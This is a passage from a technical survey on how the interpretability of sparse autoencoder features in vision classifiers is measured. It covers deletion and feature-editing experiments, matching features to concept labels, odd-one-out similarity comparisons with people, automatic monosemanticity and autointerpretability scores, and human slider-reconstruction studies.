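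The paper's conclusion calls the performance "comparable" to LIME's, but the figures favour the Naples method by a wide margin. They may exaggerate its advantage. The hierarchical test deletes all the small pieces of the most relevant large region before it moves to the next one, so a whole dog can be removed within a few steps. LIME normally learns its weights from greyed-out patches, but here it had to predict the effect of noise. Its scores are also so low that covering regions in LIME's order hardly affected the classifier, which may be due as much to the settings as to the method.

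The VAE's ten latent features scored 0.595. Apicella and colleagues list this score with the STL-10 results, but it almost certainly belongs with the Aberdeen faces, because they trained the VAE on those faces and based its curves on 50 of them. They compared the VAE's ranking only with a random order of the same latent features, and they warn against comparing 0.595 with the other scores.

The warning is sound because noise in one region leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, whereas changing one latent feature can alter the whole decoded face. The altered face may still look like a face, unlike the noisy photograph. If the decoded faces also lack the residual, some of the drop comes from the lost detail and should not be attributed to any of the ten features. The random-order baseline would lose the same detail, so it is the fairer comparison.

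The face classifier had two labels, male and female. If its probability for the original label started at 1 at most, an average drop of 0.595 means that the probability averaged 0.405 or less along the curve. A classifier with no evidence for either label might give a probability near 0.5, so the altered faces seem to have pushed it towards the opposite label, as the noise-filled regions did in the flat and hierarchical tests. A large AOPC can therefore partly reflect evidence that the replacement added.

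### Editing one feature inside the network

SAEs allow a more precise intervention, because a program can change one feature in the network's activations and leave the photograph as it is. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this with vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compute a list of activations for each. The program encodes the activations $a$ as a code $z$, stores the reconstruction error, changes feature $j$ from $z_j$ to $z_j'$, decodes the result and adds the stored error back. Everything else cancels:

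$$a'=a+(z_j'-z_j)\,d_j$$

Setting $z_j'$ to zero subtracts exactly what the feature contributed, and the rest of the network then runs on $a'$. Without the stored error, a user could mistake the effect of poor reconstruction for the effect of the feature.

Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on CLIP's activations, and trained a linear classifier that recognised 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. In a photograph of a blue jay, they selected the wing and found a feature that responded to blue feathers in other pictures. When they suppressed this feature, the classifier's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed the prediction for a tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. For a Canada warbler, suppressing the feature for its black necklace changed the prediction to Wilson's warbler, which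 has no necklace.

These cases are more informative than a drop in score, because we can use the feature's interpretation to predict which wrong answer should appear. The same team also edited DINOv2, an image network trained without text, in a task that labels every part of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" feature in all patches changed the sand's label to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. Suppressing a "car" feature removed the cars and a van from the labeled scene.

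All of this evidence comes from selected examples. Stevens and colleagues found the features by hand through an interactive display, and they report no success rate over a set of birds and no comparison with randomly chosen features. Their examples show that such edits can work, but not how likely a randomly chosen feature is to behave like "blue feathers".

### Aircraft parts

Sharma's aircraft study from June 2026 includes the controls, and its results are less encouraging. The classifier distinguished 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy, and the SAE accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the classifier's last activations. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to respond to recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, the tests used the 50 patches that activated it most.

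One test blurred the selected patch of the photograph, or a three-by-three block around it. Another left the photograph unchanged and set the feature to zero, either at its strongest position or at all 49 positions in the activation grid. The controls were random regions and random features.

| Change | Drop in correct class's logit | Same for random control | Predictions changed | Same for random control |
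|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur a block of patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Suppress feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

Blurring the block lowered the correct class's score about 46 times as much as suppressing the feature everywhere. This is partly because the network averages its activations over the 49 positions before the final layer, so a change at one position has little effect. Blurring also removes what all the other features would have detected in the block. Sharma concludes that the evidence for an aircraft is spread over many features and places, and that no single feature is decisive.

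Both random controls are weaker than they look. A patch that strongly activates a landing-gear feature nearly always lies on the aircraft, while a random patch may show sky or tarmac. Random blocks near the edge of the image also covered fewer patches, because Sharma clipped them at the boundary. Comparing each block with another block on the same aircraft would test whether the region where the feature is most active matters more to the classifier than other parts of the aircraft. Most of the random features were probably already at zero, so suppressing them could not change the classifier's output.

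The effects also varied a lot between features. Blurring the block changed 54% of predictions for a feature that responded mainly to flap track fairings (the housings under a wing), but only 4% for one that responded to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737. The eight features were chosen because they looked interpretable, so we can't infer from them what is typical of the other 8,184.

A feature also may not depend mainly on the patch where it is most active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) started with a blank image and added patches from the original image one at a time, measuring how fast an SAE feature in CLIP recovered. Patches chosen by tracing the feature's value back to the input restored the feature much better than the patches where it was most active. A transformer mixes information between patches, so a feature can be active on a fox's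 ear because of something elsewhere in the picture. The aircraft network has a different architecture, but a blurring test on any network could miss some of the evidence in this way.

### A feature that removes a class

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) found a much larger effect from single features. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish ten ImageNet classes, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. Flovik trained an SAE on its last activations and picked the feature with the largest average activation for each class. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. The result was similar for ten SAEs trained from different random starts.

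The contrast with the aircraft study has at least two causes. A feature that responds to little besides churches is nearly a church detector, so removing it should make the classifier much worse at recognizing churches. Aircraft families resemble each other, and Sharma's SAE had 8,192 features across which the evidence could be spread.

Flovik's edit is also harsher than subtraction. SALVE reduces the weight that class $c$ gives to activation $i$, according to the size of that activation's entry $d_{ji}$ in the feature's atom:

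$$w'_{ci}=w_{ci}\,\max\bigl(0,\;1-\alpha\,|d_{ji}|\bigr)$$

If two activations have values of 3 and 2 and weights of 1, the logit for "church" is 5. A feature with value 2 and atom $(0.8,\,0.6)$ contributes 2.8, so subtracting the feature leaves 2.2. With $\alpha=2$, SALVE instead sets both weights to zero, so the logit falls to 0 and also loses the 2.2 that came from other features. Flovik got similar results by adding or subtracting the feature's direction in the activations, but that edit's strength is also adjustable and can exceed the feature's actual value.

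A "tower" feature is closer to the middle-level features in the hypothesis. It was active for churches and for old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on accuracy for churches, perhaps because the classifier could still use other evidence for them, such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly. A person who recognised the feature as "tower" would probably have expected accuracy to fall most on churches.

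### Turning features up

Other experiments strengthen features instead of removing them. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set one SAE feature to the same value in every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed across thousands of words. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 (11%) had a strong, concentrated effect, and about 100 could direct all the probability to one concept. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features could steer CLIP toward about 550 of 5,000 concepts and the neurons toward about 50. But similar proportions of features and neurons were steerable, so the SAE's advantage comes largely from having many more units.

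These figures measure a feature's effect when researchers artificially raise its value. Joseph and colleagues raised values as far as 150, where the effects stopped growing, and they acknowledge that such settings may take the network outside its normal range. At that strength, a feature could make CLIP label every picture "dragon" even if it contributes almost nothing to CLIP's ordinary answers. Their experiments suppressing features are better evidence of how CLIP ordinarily uses them. CLIP can mislabel a photograph if someone writes "tiger" across it, and suppressing features that respond to written text protected against this error better than the best earlier defence.

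An improvement in accuracy is not necessarily evidence for individual features either. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, strengthened all of an image's active SAE features by the same factor and used the change to adjust CLIP's activations. Accuracy rose by up to 4.12 percentage points, from 63.96% to 68.08% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Before a final rescaling, their method amounts to

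$$a\;\longrightarrow\;a+\alpha\,(a-b)+\alpha\,\epsilon$$

where $b$ is approximately the average activation, $\epsilon$ is the SAE's reconstruction minus $a$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The adjustment pushes each image away from the average image. If reconstruction were perfect, $\epsilon$ would be zero and the dictionary would drop out of the formula, so any other perfect dictionary would give the same gain.

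Choosing which features to strengthen helped far more. When Chatzoudis and colleagues used the true labels of similar images to choose, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 21.44 points to 85.40%. But most of the gain came from the labels, since the same procedure without an SAE reached 84.12%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the procedure did better without the SAE. Chatzoudis and colleagues infer that the features most useful for rebuilding activations are not necessarily the most useful for classification. This is a problem for any explanation that shows users only the most active features.

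### Does the effect survive retraining?

The effect of removing "the snow feature" might belong to a single training run of the SAE. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, which matches images to text as CLIP does. Li paired each feature with a counterpart from another seed, choosing the pairs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. If removing the first feature changes the network's output by $\delta$ and removing its counterpart changes it by $\delta'$, the mismatch is

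$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

A pair passed if this value was at most 0.25, which means the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first.

In the middle layer of DINOv2, 12% of 2,560 pairs passed, compared with 41% in a late layer of SigLIP and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller SAE. In the middle layer, 208 of the 512 pairs that Li classed as strong matches failed despite their similar directions, because two features can point the same way and still be active on different parts of an image. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random atoms, but this is a weak control, because a random direction is unlikely to match anything closely.

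Flovik's class features persisted after retraining, so the most prominent features may be the most dependable. For other features, researchers need to repeat a deletion result from one SAE on a second SAE before treating it as a fact about the classifier.

### Use and understandability

If removing a feature lowers the score by more than a fair control does, the classifier's output depends on that feature, at least for those images and that kind of removal. A small drop is harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier labels an image "fox" when it detects either pointed ears or a bushy tail. Removing one changes nothing if the other is visible, even though the classifier uses both. Removing features in groups, as Sharma recommends for future work, would reveal this redundancy. AOPC partly does so already, because its deletions are cumulative.

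AOPC is calculated from a ranking of the units, a way to replace each unit, and the classifier's scores, so it doesn't take into account whether people understand the units. Swapping the names "ear" and "snow", or removing every name, would not change the result. The barely visible high frequencies that de Mijolla and colleagues found behind one classifier's mistake could do very well on a deletion test.

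The bird experiments come closest to connecting the two questions, because the name "blue feathers" led to a correct prediction about the classifier. But the researchers chose both the name and the photograph. The classifier's label could have changed from "blue jay" to "nutcracker" just as easily if the feature stood for blue feathers against green leaves, or for blue things in general.

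## Comparisons with human labels, similarity judgements and automatic scores

Removing a feature can show that a classifier depends on it, but not that people would recognise it. Asking people about every feature takes a long time when an SAE has thousands. Researchers therefore often compare features with existing human labels for images or with people's judgements of which objects are alike, or they score the features automatically.

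### Matching features to labelled concepts

David Bau and colleagues introduced the comparison with labels in 2017, under the name Network Dissection. They assembled images with labels for objects, parts, textures and other concepts, many of them precise to the pixel. For each neuron, they marked the areas $A$ where it was most active and compared them with the areas $C$ that showed a given concept:

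$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

If a neuron's areas cover 100 pixels, the fox ears cover 80, and 60 pixels belong to both, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if this value, computed over all the images together, exceeded 0.04, a low threshold. Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes of a layer's activations, which preserved all the layer's information but left fewer concepts with a detector. Researchers can therefore use labels to distinguish between sets of axes that have the same reconstruction error.

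Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, apply the same idea to SAEs. They treat a feature as on if its value is above zero, and compare the images where it is on with the images that people labelled with a concept. Precision $P$ is the share of the feature's images that show the concept, and recall $R$ is the share of the concept's images where the feature is on. The two combine into the $F_1$ score, which De Santis and colleagues also used:

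$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An SAE may split one concept among several features, so Klotz and colleagues also match each concept to a group of up to three features by default. Their algorithm picks the best feature, then adds the feature that best covers the remaining images. It counts the concept as detected if any feature in the group is on. Suppose four birds out of ten have a striped belly. Feature A is on for two of the four and for no other bird, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.67. Feature B is on for the other two and for one bird without stripes, which gives 0.57. Together, they cover all four striped birds and one without stripes, which raises the score to 0.89.

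Large dictionaries are more likely to contain a feature that matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

They trained SAEs on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2 for two photo datasets. CUB has 200 bird species with labels for 312 attributes, such as the shape of the bill, and COCO has everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. The dictionaries ranged from 128 to 4,096 features. The four types of SAE differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse. TopK keeps the largest values for each image (here 32), BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across a batch of images, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own.

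### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match a label just because the labelled object often appears alongside what the feature represents. For the COCO label "sports ball", the four images that most activated the matching feature all involved tennis, but one showed no ball, so the feature may represent tennis instead.

Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to edit photographs. In the bird pictures they changed one attribute, for instance from a solid belly to a striped one, and in the COCO pictures they removed one kind of object. After checking, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The score for this test is

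$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the features matched to the new attribute, which should switch on, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average change in those matched to the old one, which should switch off. If the "striped" features switch on in 60% of pairs, the "solid" features switch off in 50%, and none change in the opposite direction, the score is $0.6-(-0.5)=1.1$. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for COCO, where nothing is added.

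The edits are imperfect. In a blind recheck of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, the reviewers rejected about 11%. Features matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone also changed in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO, rates that Klotz and colleagues consider low.

Groups of features matched the labels better than single features did, for both networks and all four types of SAE. With CLIP on COCO, the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline with 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048, when each concept could have up to ten features. The bird attributes were harder to match than the COCO objects. On birds, a larger dictionary did not always help:

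| SAE type | Size with best match, CLIP | Size with best match, DINOv2 | Edit test in larger dictionaries, CLIP | Edit test in larger dictionaries, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | 512 | Follows the match | Fairly stable |
| Matryoshka | 256 | 256 | Follows the match | Best at the largest sizes |
| TopK | 2,048 | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls |
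| JumpReLU | Still rising at 4,096 | Still rising at 4,096 | Fairly stable | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls moderately |

The TopK row shows why the edit test is necessary. As the dictionary grew, its features matched the labels better but responded less reliably when the attribute itself changed. The results on COCO with CLIP were similar. The match with labels improved up to about 512 to 1,024 features and then levelled off, while the edit scores of three SAE types fell in larger dictionaries. With DINOv2, the edit scores fell only slightly.

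Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. For birds, these may work best partly because the training set is small, at about 6,000 photographs. Two SAE types became worse at rebuilding new images as their dictionaries grew, a sign of overfitting. On COCO, however, reconstruction kept improving while the edit scores fell, so overfitting is not the whole explanation. These "moderate" dictionaries are also much smaller than those in other studies. They have 256 or 512 features, while CLIP's output has at least 768 numbers. SAEs usually have more features than there are numbers in the data they rebuild.

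### What a list of labels leaves out

Like TCAV's concept banks, the comparison covers only concepts that someone has listed. A feature for a photographer's watermark, for example, would fail this test even if everyone could recognise it. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched features represent backgrounds or low-level properties that matter to the network.

A low score can also come from the labels instead of the features. The labels on the list can be more specific than the features. For the bird attribute "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most activated the matched features did not have the label, because the birds were orange on their undersides. A person could easily understand these features as "orange feathers", but the comparison counts the images as errors. In another case, the features activated on birds with striped breasts that the original annotators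 had labelled wrongly.

Rare concepts cause a different problem. None of the four images retrieved for "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts, probably because the SAE had seen too few examples to learn the concept. Unlike the orange feathers case, this is a real gap in the dictionary, but both failures can produce the same low score.

### The odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Nobody tells the person which property to use, so the task avoids a fixed list of concepts. Martin Hebart and colleagues modelled such choices by giving each object a list of numbers $x$, none of them negative. The model's probability that people will pick $k$ as the odd one out, and so treat $i$ and $j$ as the similar pair, is

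$$p(k\text{ is odd})=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, animal-related and orange. A fox has the values $(1.5,\,1)$, a grey cat $(1.5,\,0)$ and a carrot $(0,\,1.5)$. The dot products are 2.25 for fox and cat, 1.5 for fox and carrot, and 0 for cat and carrot. The model predicts that 63% of people will pick the carrot, 30% the cat and 7% the fox.

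Training adjusts the numbers to predict people's choices, with a penalty that keeps most of the numbers near zero. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a version with 66 dimensions, based on 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. Some dimensions describe appearance, such as "red" and "round", and others describe what an object is, such as "animal-related".

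The judgements alone do not determine these dimensions, because rotating all the lists of numbers together leaves every prediction unchanged. The ban on negative numbers and the sparsity penalty favour one set of axes over another. People name the dimensions afterwards, as they do with an SAE's features.

Most of these dimensions are also broader than middle-level features. The original model used one picture per object, so its numbers for "apple" might fit a red apple but not a green one. People comparing whole objects also have little reason to single out a part such as an ear. *Core dimensions of human material perception* comes closer to middle-level features by using 600 photographs of materials. It derived 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgements, including "green" and "repetitive".

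### Which dimensions people and networks share

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applies the same test to networks. It compares a network's internal vectors for three pictures, treats the two most similar as the pair, and counts how often the remaining picture is the one people chose. The networks represented some human concepts well, including animals and food, but not others, such as royal and sports-related objects. A linear transformation fitted to people's choices considerably improved the networks' agreement with people, so much of the necessary information was already in the networks, but the similarities between their vectors weighted it wrongly.

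People and networks can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared those reasons in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They generated odd-one-out choices from the activations of VGG16, the classifier the Naples group explained, and fitted the same kind of model to these choices as to the human ones. This gave two sets of dimensions that they could compare directly.

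Both sets contain visual and semantic dimensions, and many dimensions mix the two. But people rely mostly on meaning, while the network relies more on visual properties such as shape and colour. The Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* calls this a "visual bias". A person might group a fox with a fish because both are animals, while a network might group the fox with an orange cushion.

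Even the dimensions that people and the network seem to share match only roughly. The network has an animal-related dimension that passed several of the usual tests, in which Mahner and colleagues looked at which parts of an image influenced it, generated images that activated it strongly, and edited images to change it. Only the direct comparison with the human dimension showed that the network's version missed many animals and included many things that are not animals. A user who saw only its strongest examples would probably name it "animal" and then misread some explanations that mention it.

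Results from a single classifier may not hold for others. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 vision models and found that the dimensions many of them share tend to capture high-level, conceptual properties. VGG16's visual bias may therefore be stronger in dimensions it does not share with other models. Developers can also train a network to fit human judgements, as Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) do in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* by reorganising its representations. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a system that can identify hundreds of makes of car but may miss what a car and an aeroplane have in common. Better overall agreement with people does not necessarily make individual features easier to understand.

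Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained SAEs on every layer of six vision networks and compared the features with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. For each small volume of visual cortex, they found the feature with the most similar activity across the images. The best similarity was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match, but the average was only about 0.24. The features that best matched brain areas for faces, bodies, places, words and food responded to those same things. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* found that models with more of the widely shared dimensions were better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74), and *Universal dimensions of visual representation* made a similar comparison with human brain scans. These results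 suggest that networks and brains pick up some of the same structure in images, but they are weak evidence that people can understand the features, because people cannot inspect their own visual cortex and much of what it computes has no everyday name.

### Scoring how alike a feature's images are

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, use neither labels nor new human judgements to score a feature. Their monosemanticity score measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other. A separate network turns every image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. With $\tilde a_n$ as the feature's activation for image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is an average similarity that gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate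 the feature:

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

The equation printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which cannot produce the scores the paper reports. Suppose a feature is fully active for 10 images out of 1,000 and those 10 are identical. Dividing by the total weight gives the correct score of 1, but dividing by the number of pairs gives about 0.00009, because nearly all the pairs have zero weight.

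Pach and colleagues compared the score with people's judgements. Each question showed two sets of 16 images, each set containing the strongest examples for one feature or neuron, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each decided by a majority of three answers. People agreed with the score 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were nearly equal and rose steadily as the gap between them grew. For the largest gaps, it was 93.5% according to the main text but 100% according to a table in the appendix.

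This is good evidence that the score tracks how coherent a set of strong examples looks. But the participants did not have to describe what the images had in common or predict which new images would activate the feature. They could have chosen a set of 16 similar microscope slides without knowing what they showed.

The score is less convincing as a comparison between SAE features and ordinary neurons. In CLIP's last layer, the neurons' scores averaged 0.0135 and hardly varied, while the features of the best SAE averaged 0.23. Most neurons are active to some degree for every image, so their scores are close to the average similarity of all image pairs. A neuron whose 16 strongest images all showed foxes could still score about 0.01. An SAE feature is zero for most images, so only the few that activate it affect its score. A feature active for only two near-identical photographs would score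 almost 1.

Sparsity alone can therefore change the score. When Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over whole dictionaries, it barely distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one or from random activations. Their own label-matching scores dropped clearly in the last two cases, and the edit score fell to nearly zero.

### Letting a language model describe and predict

Prediction is a more demanding test than similarity. In work on language models, one model describes a feature and a second uses the description to predict when the feature will be active. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this autointerpretability score, or AIS, to images in September 2026. Their procedure has five steps:

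1. They train an SAE on a vision network's activations for small patches of each image.
2. They divide each image into a four-by-four grid, and a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describes the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
3. For one feature, they take the ten images that activate it most. A language model from the Gemma family reads the captions for five of them, along with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes one sentence about what activates the feature.
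4. The same model reads that sentence and the captions for the other five images and five random ones. It then predicts the activation in all 160 squares.
5. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

One feature was described as "green vegetation", with details about leaves and grass, and scored 0.76. The model often predicted 8 or 9 where the true value was 5, but such differences in scale don't lower the correlation as long as the high and low values fall in the right places.

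When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the captions carry useful information. The score also depends on the language model. For the same SAE, it was 0.20 with the smallest Gemma model and 0.35 with a model of 12 billion parameters. A low score may therefore result from an obscure feature, a poor caption or a weak model, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these causes.

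They also surveyed 21 people, who did the same task as the language model for two features from an SAE trained on bird photographs, one for tree branches and one for water. Participants saw five images with the activations written on them, described what the feature responded to, then marked the squares of ten new images as low, medium or high. They took 25 minutes on average to do both features.

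| Feature | Score with the language model | Average score of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Images that were easier for people also tended to be easier for the model, with a correlation of 0.62 across only 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Chiaburu and colleagues had excluded five of the 21 participants because they gave missing or very vague descriptions of both features. This makes sense for checking whether the model behaves like a person who has understood the feature, but it makes the survey a poor guide to how many people understand it, because some of the excluded participants may have been unable to tell what the images had in common.

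### Whether the scores agree

The main experiment covered 27 combinations of three datasets, three vision networks and three types of SAE. The datasets were CUB, a 100-class part of ImageNet, and Caltech 101, which has pictures of everyday objects. The networks were DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. The SAEs were "vanilla", the kind Sharma used; TopK, which kept 20% of the features active; and matching pursuit, which selected one atom at a time, up to 100. Every SAE had 12,288 features, and the language model described up to 200 of the most active in each. The table gives averages over the nine combinations for each type of SAE. "Closest atoms" is the cosine similarity of the two most similar atoms in a dictionary.

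| SAE type | Features active | Variance explained | Closest atoms | Monosemanticity | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 96% | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 94% | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The clearest result of the study is that all three types rebuilt the activations about equally well, but their AIS values differ by a factor of four. Good reconstruction is therefore almost no indication of whether a description of the features will predict their activity.

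Chiaburu and colleagues conclude more broadly that established SAE metrics correlate neither with one another nor with AIS. The first claim is slightly too strong, because three pairs of metrics had correlations beyond ±0.6. These pairs were all among the share of active features, the similarity of the closest atoms, and the distance of atoms from real activations. Only one of the three correlations had the expected sign. One of the two unexpected results was that sparser SAEs had more similar atoms, whereas under the linear representation hypothesis codes should be sparse and atoms nearly perpendicular.

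The vanilla SAEs may explain that surprise. The similarity of their closest atoms was 0.3146 on all three datasets with DINOv2, and 0.2111 on all three with each of the other networks. Training on different images is unlikely to produce values identical to four decimal places, and these values are about what 12,288 random directions would give in spaces of those sizes. The atoms had probably barely moved from their random starting points while the encoder adapted to them. If so, training did not cause their low similarity, and nearly random atoms achieved an AIS of 0.26. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that partly random SAEs for language models scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

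Chiaburu and colleagues give the version of the monosemanticity formula that divides by the number of pairs, which lowers the score of a feature that is active on few images. Their scores fall from the densest SAE to the sparsest, as this would predict, and are far below those of Pach and colleagues. Chiaburu and colleagues attribute the gap to training on patches instead of whole images, but the formula alone could produce much of it. The formula could also explain why DINOv2's raw activations scored higher than SAE features on monosemanticity (0.060 against 0.050) but lower on AIS (0.28 against 0.35). The lack of correlation between AIS and monosemanticity is therefore weak evidence about the score that Pach and colleagues validated with people.

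The two scores could still disagree after a correction, because they measure different things. A feature that responds to blue in any setting might score low on monosemanticity, since the network that compares images rates a blue car and a blue bird as dissimilar, but the word "blue" would still predict the feature well. Conversely, a feature may score high on monosemanticity because its images all look alike, yet respond to a detail that no caption mentions.

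### From an average score to one explanation

A person who reads an explanation sees a few features that were active for one photograph, so the names of those features need to be right for that photograph. Suppose a program names a feature "striped belly" because its $F_1$ with that label is 0.6. The feature might be active only for striped bellies but miss 57% of them, in which case the name is correct whenever the feature appears in an explanation. Another feature with the same score might be active for every striped belly but also for many other birds, so that the name is wrong 57% of the time. Precision is therefore more useful than recall to someone reading a single explanation, but it can't be determined from $F_1$ alone. Recall matters more for a global claim, such as how often the classifier uses striped bellies.

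The averages from Chiaburu and colleagues also cover only the most active features in each SAE, but the results of Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that less active features may decide a particular case. To measure whether explanations are readable, researchers would have to score the features that appear in them, weighted by how often each appears.

A high AIS shows that one sentence is enough to predict much of a feature's activity, but people may still not understand the feature. They may never see the sentence, or may have to work out the feature's meaning from example images, as the survey participants did. Even if they see it, they may interpret it differently from the language model that wrote it. A low AIS doesn't prove that people can't understand the feature, because they look at the image itself and can notice things that the captions and label lists leave out.

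## Experiments on whether people understand individual features

People can show that they understand a feature by using it, for instance by setting it to the right value or pointing to where it will be active. These tests need careful design, because people often find ways to get the right answer without understanding the feature.

### Rebuilding an image with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people one slider for each latent feature of an autoencoder. The screen showed a target image beside the decoder's output for the current slider positions, and people moved the sliders until the two images matched. The target came from the same decoder, so a match was always possible. Someone who knows that one slider sets size and another sets horizontal position can match the target with few adjustments.

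They used two synthetic datasets. dSprites has small black-and-white pictures of a single shape, with five factors: shape, rotation, size, and horizontal and vertical position. Sinelines has short time series, each the sum of a straight line and a wave:

$$x_t=z_1t+z_2+z_3\sin(z_4t+z_5)$$

The dataset's five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 crowd workers tried three sets of five sliders. One set controlled the true factors, one the features of a VAE, and one the features of a plain autoencoder, which learns only to rebuild its input. With each set, the workers moved the sliders to try to match five targets. A match required 90% agreement, and workers could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds.

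The table also gives each set's DCI score, a measure of disentanglement that reaches 1 when every latent feature follows a single factor.

| Data | Sliders control | DCI score | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| dSprites | VAE features | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder features | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
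| Sinelines | VAE features | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder features | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |

On both datasets, people did better with more disentangled features. This is some of the first evidence that disentanglement scores, which researchers compute without human participants, are related to how well people understand features. But each dataset had only three sets of sliders, and the differences between the VAE and the sets ranked just above and below it were only marginally significant. Even with sliders for the true factors, people failed a quarter of the dSprites trials, so the practical ceiling for this task is closer to 75% than to 100%.

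The two VAEs have the same DCI score, yet people found the dSprites VAE nearly as hard to understand as the plain autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the true factors. Comments from a small think-aloud pilot study suggest why. The Sinelines VAE had one slider for slope and another for height. The dSprites VAE had two sliders that moved the shape diagonally, which is the problem of rotated axes that disentanglement theory predicts. The participant who used these sliders could see what they did but found them confusing.

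### Why guessing a feature's value failed as a test

Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler task with 60 other workers. Each worker saw an image and guessed whether one hidden feature had a low, medium or high value, with example images for reference. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

When the examples were sorted into low, medium and high groups, the dSprites scores were higher for the true factors (75% correct) than for the plain autoencoder (61%), as expected. On Sinelines, the autoencoder scored higher, at 81% compared with 65% for the true factors. None of the differences in this task met the study's strict threshold for significance.

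Participants who thought aloud said they simply matched the picture to the most similar examples. For the plain autoencoder on Sinelines, the examples in a group sometimes looked so alike that this was trivial. Matching was harder for some of the true factors. A shape rotated by almost nothing looks the same as one rotated by almost a full turn, but the first counts as "low" and the second as "high". Accuracy was close to 100% for shape, size and slope, and close to 33% for rotation and phase.

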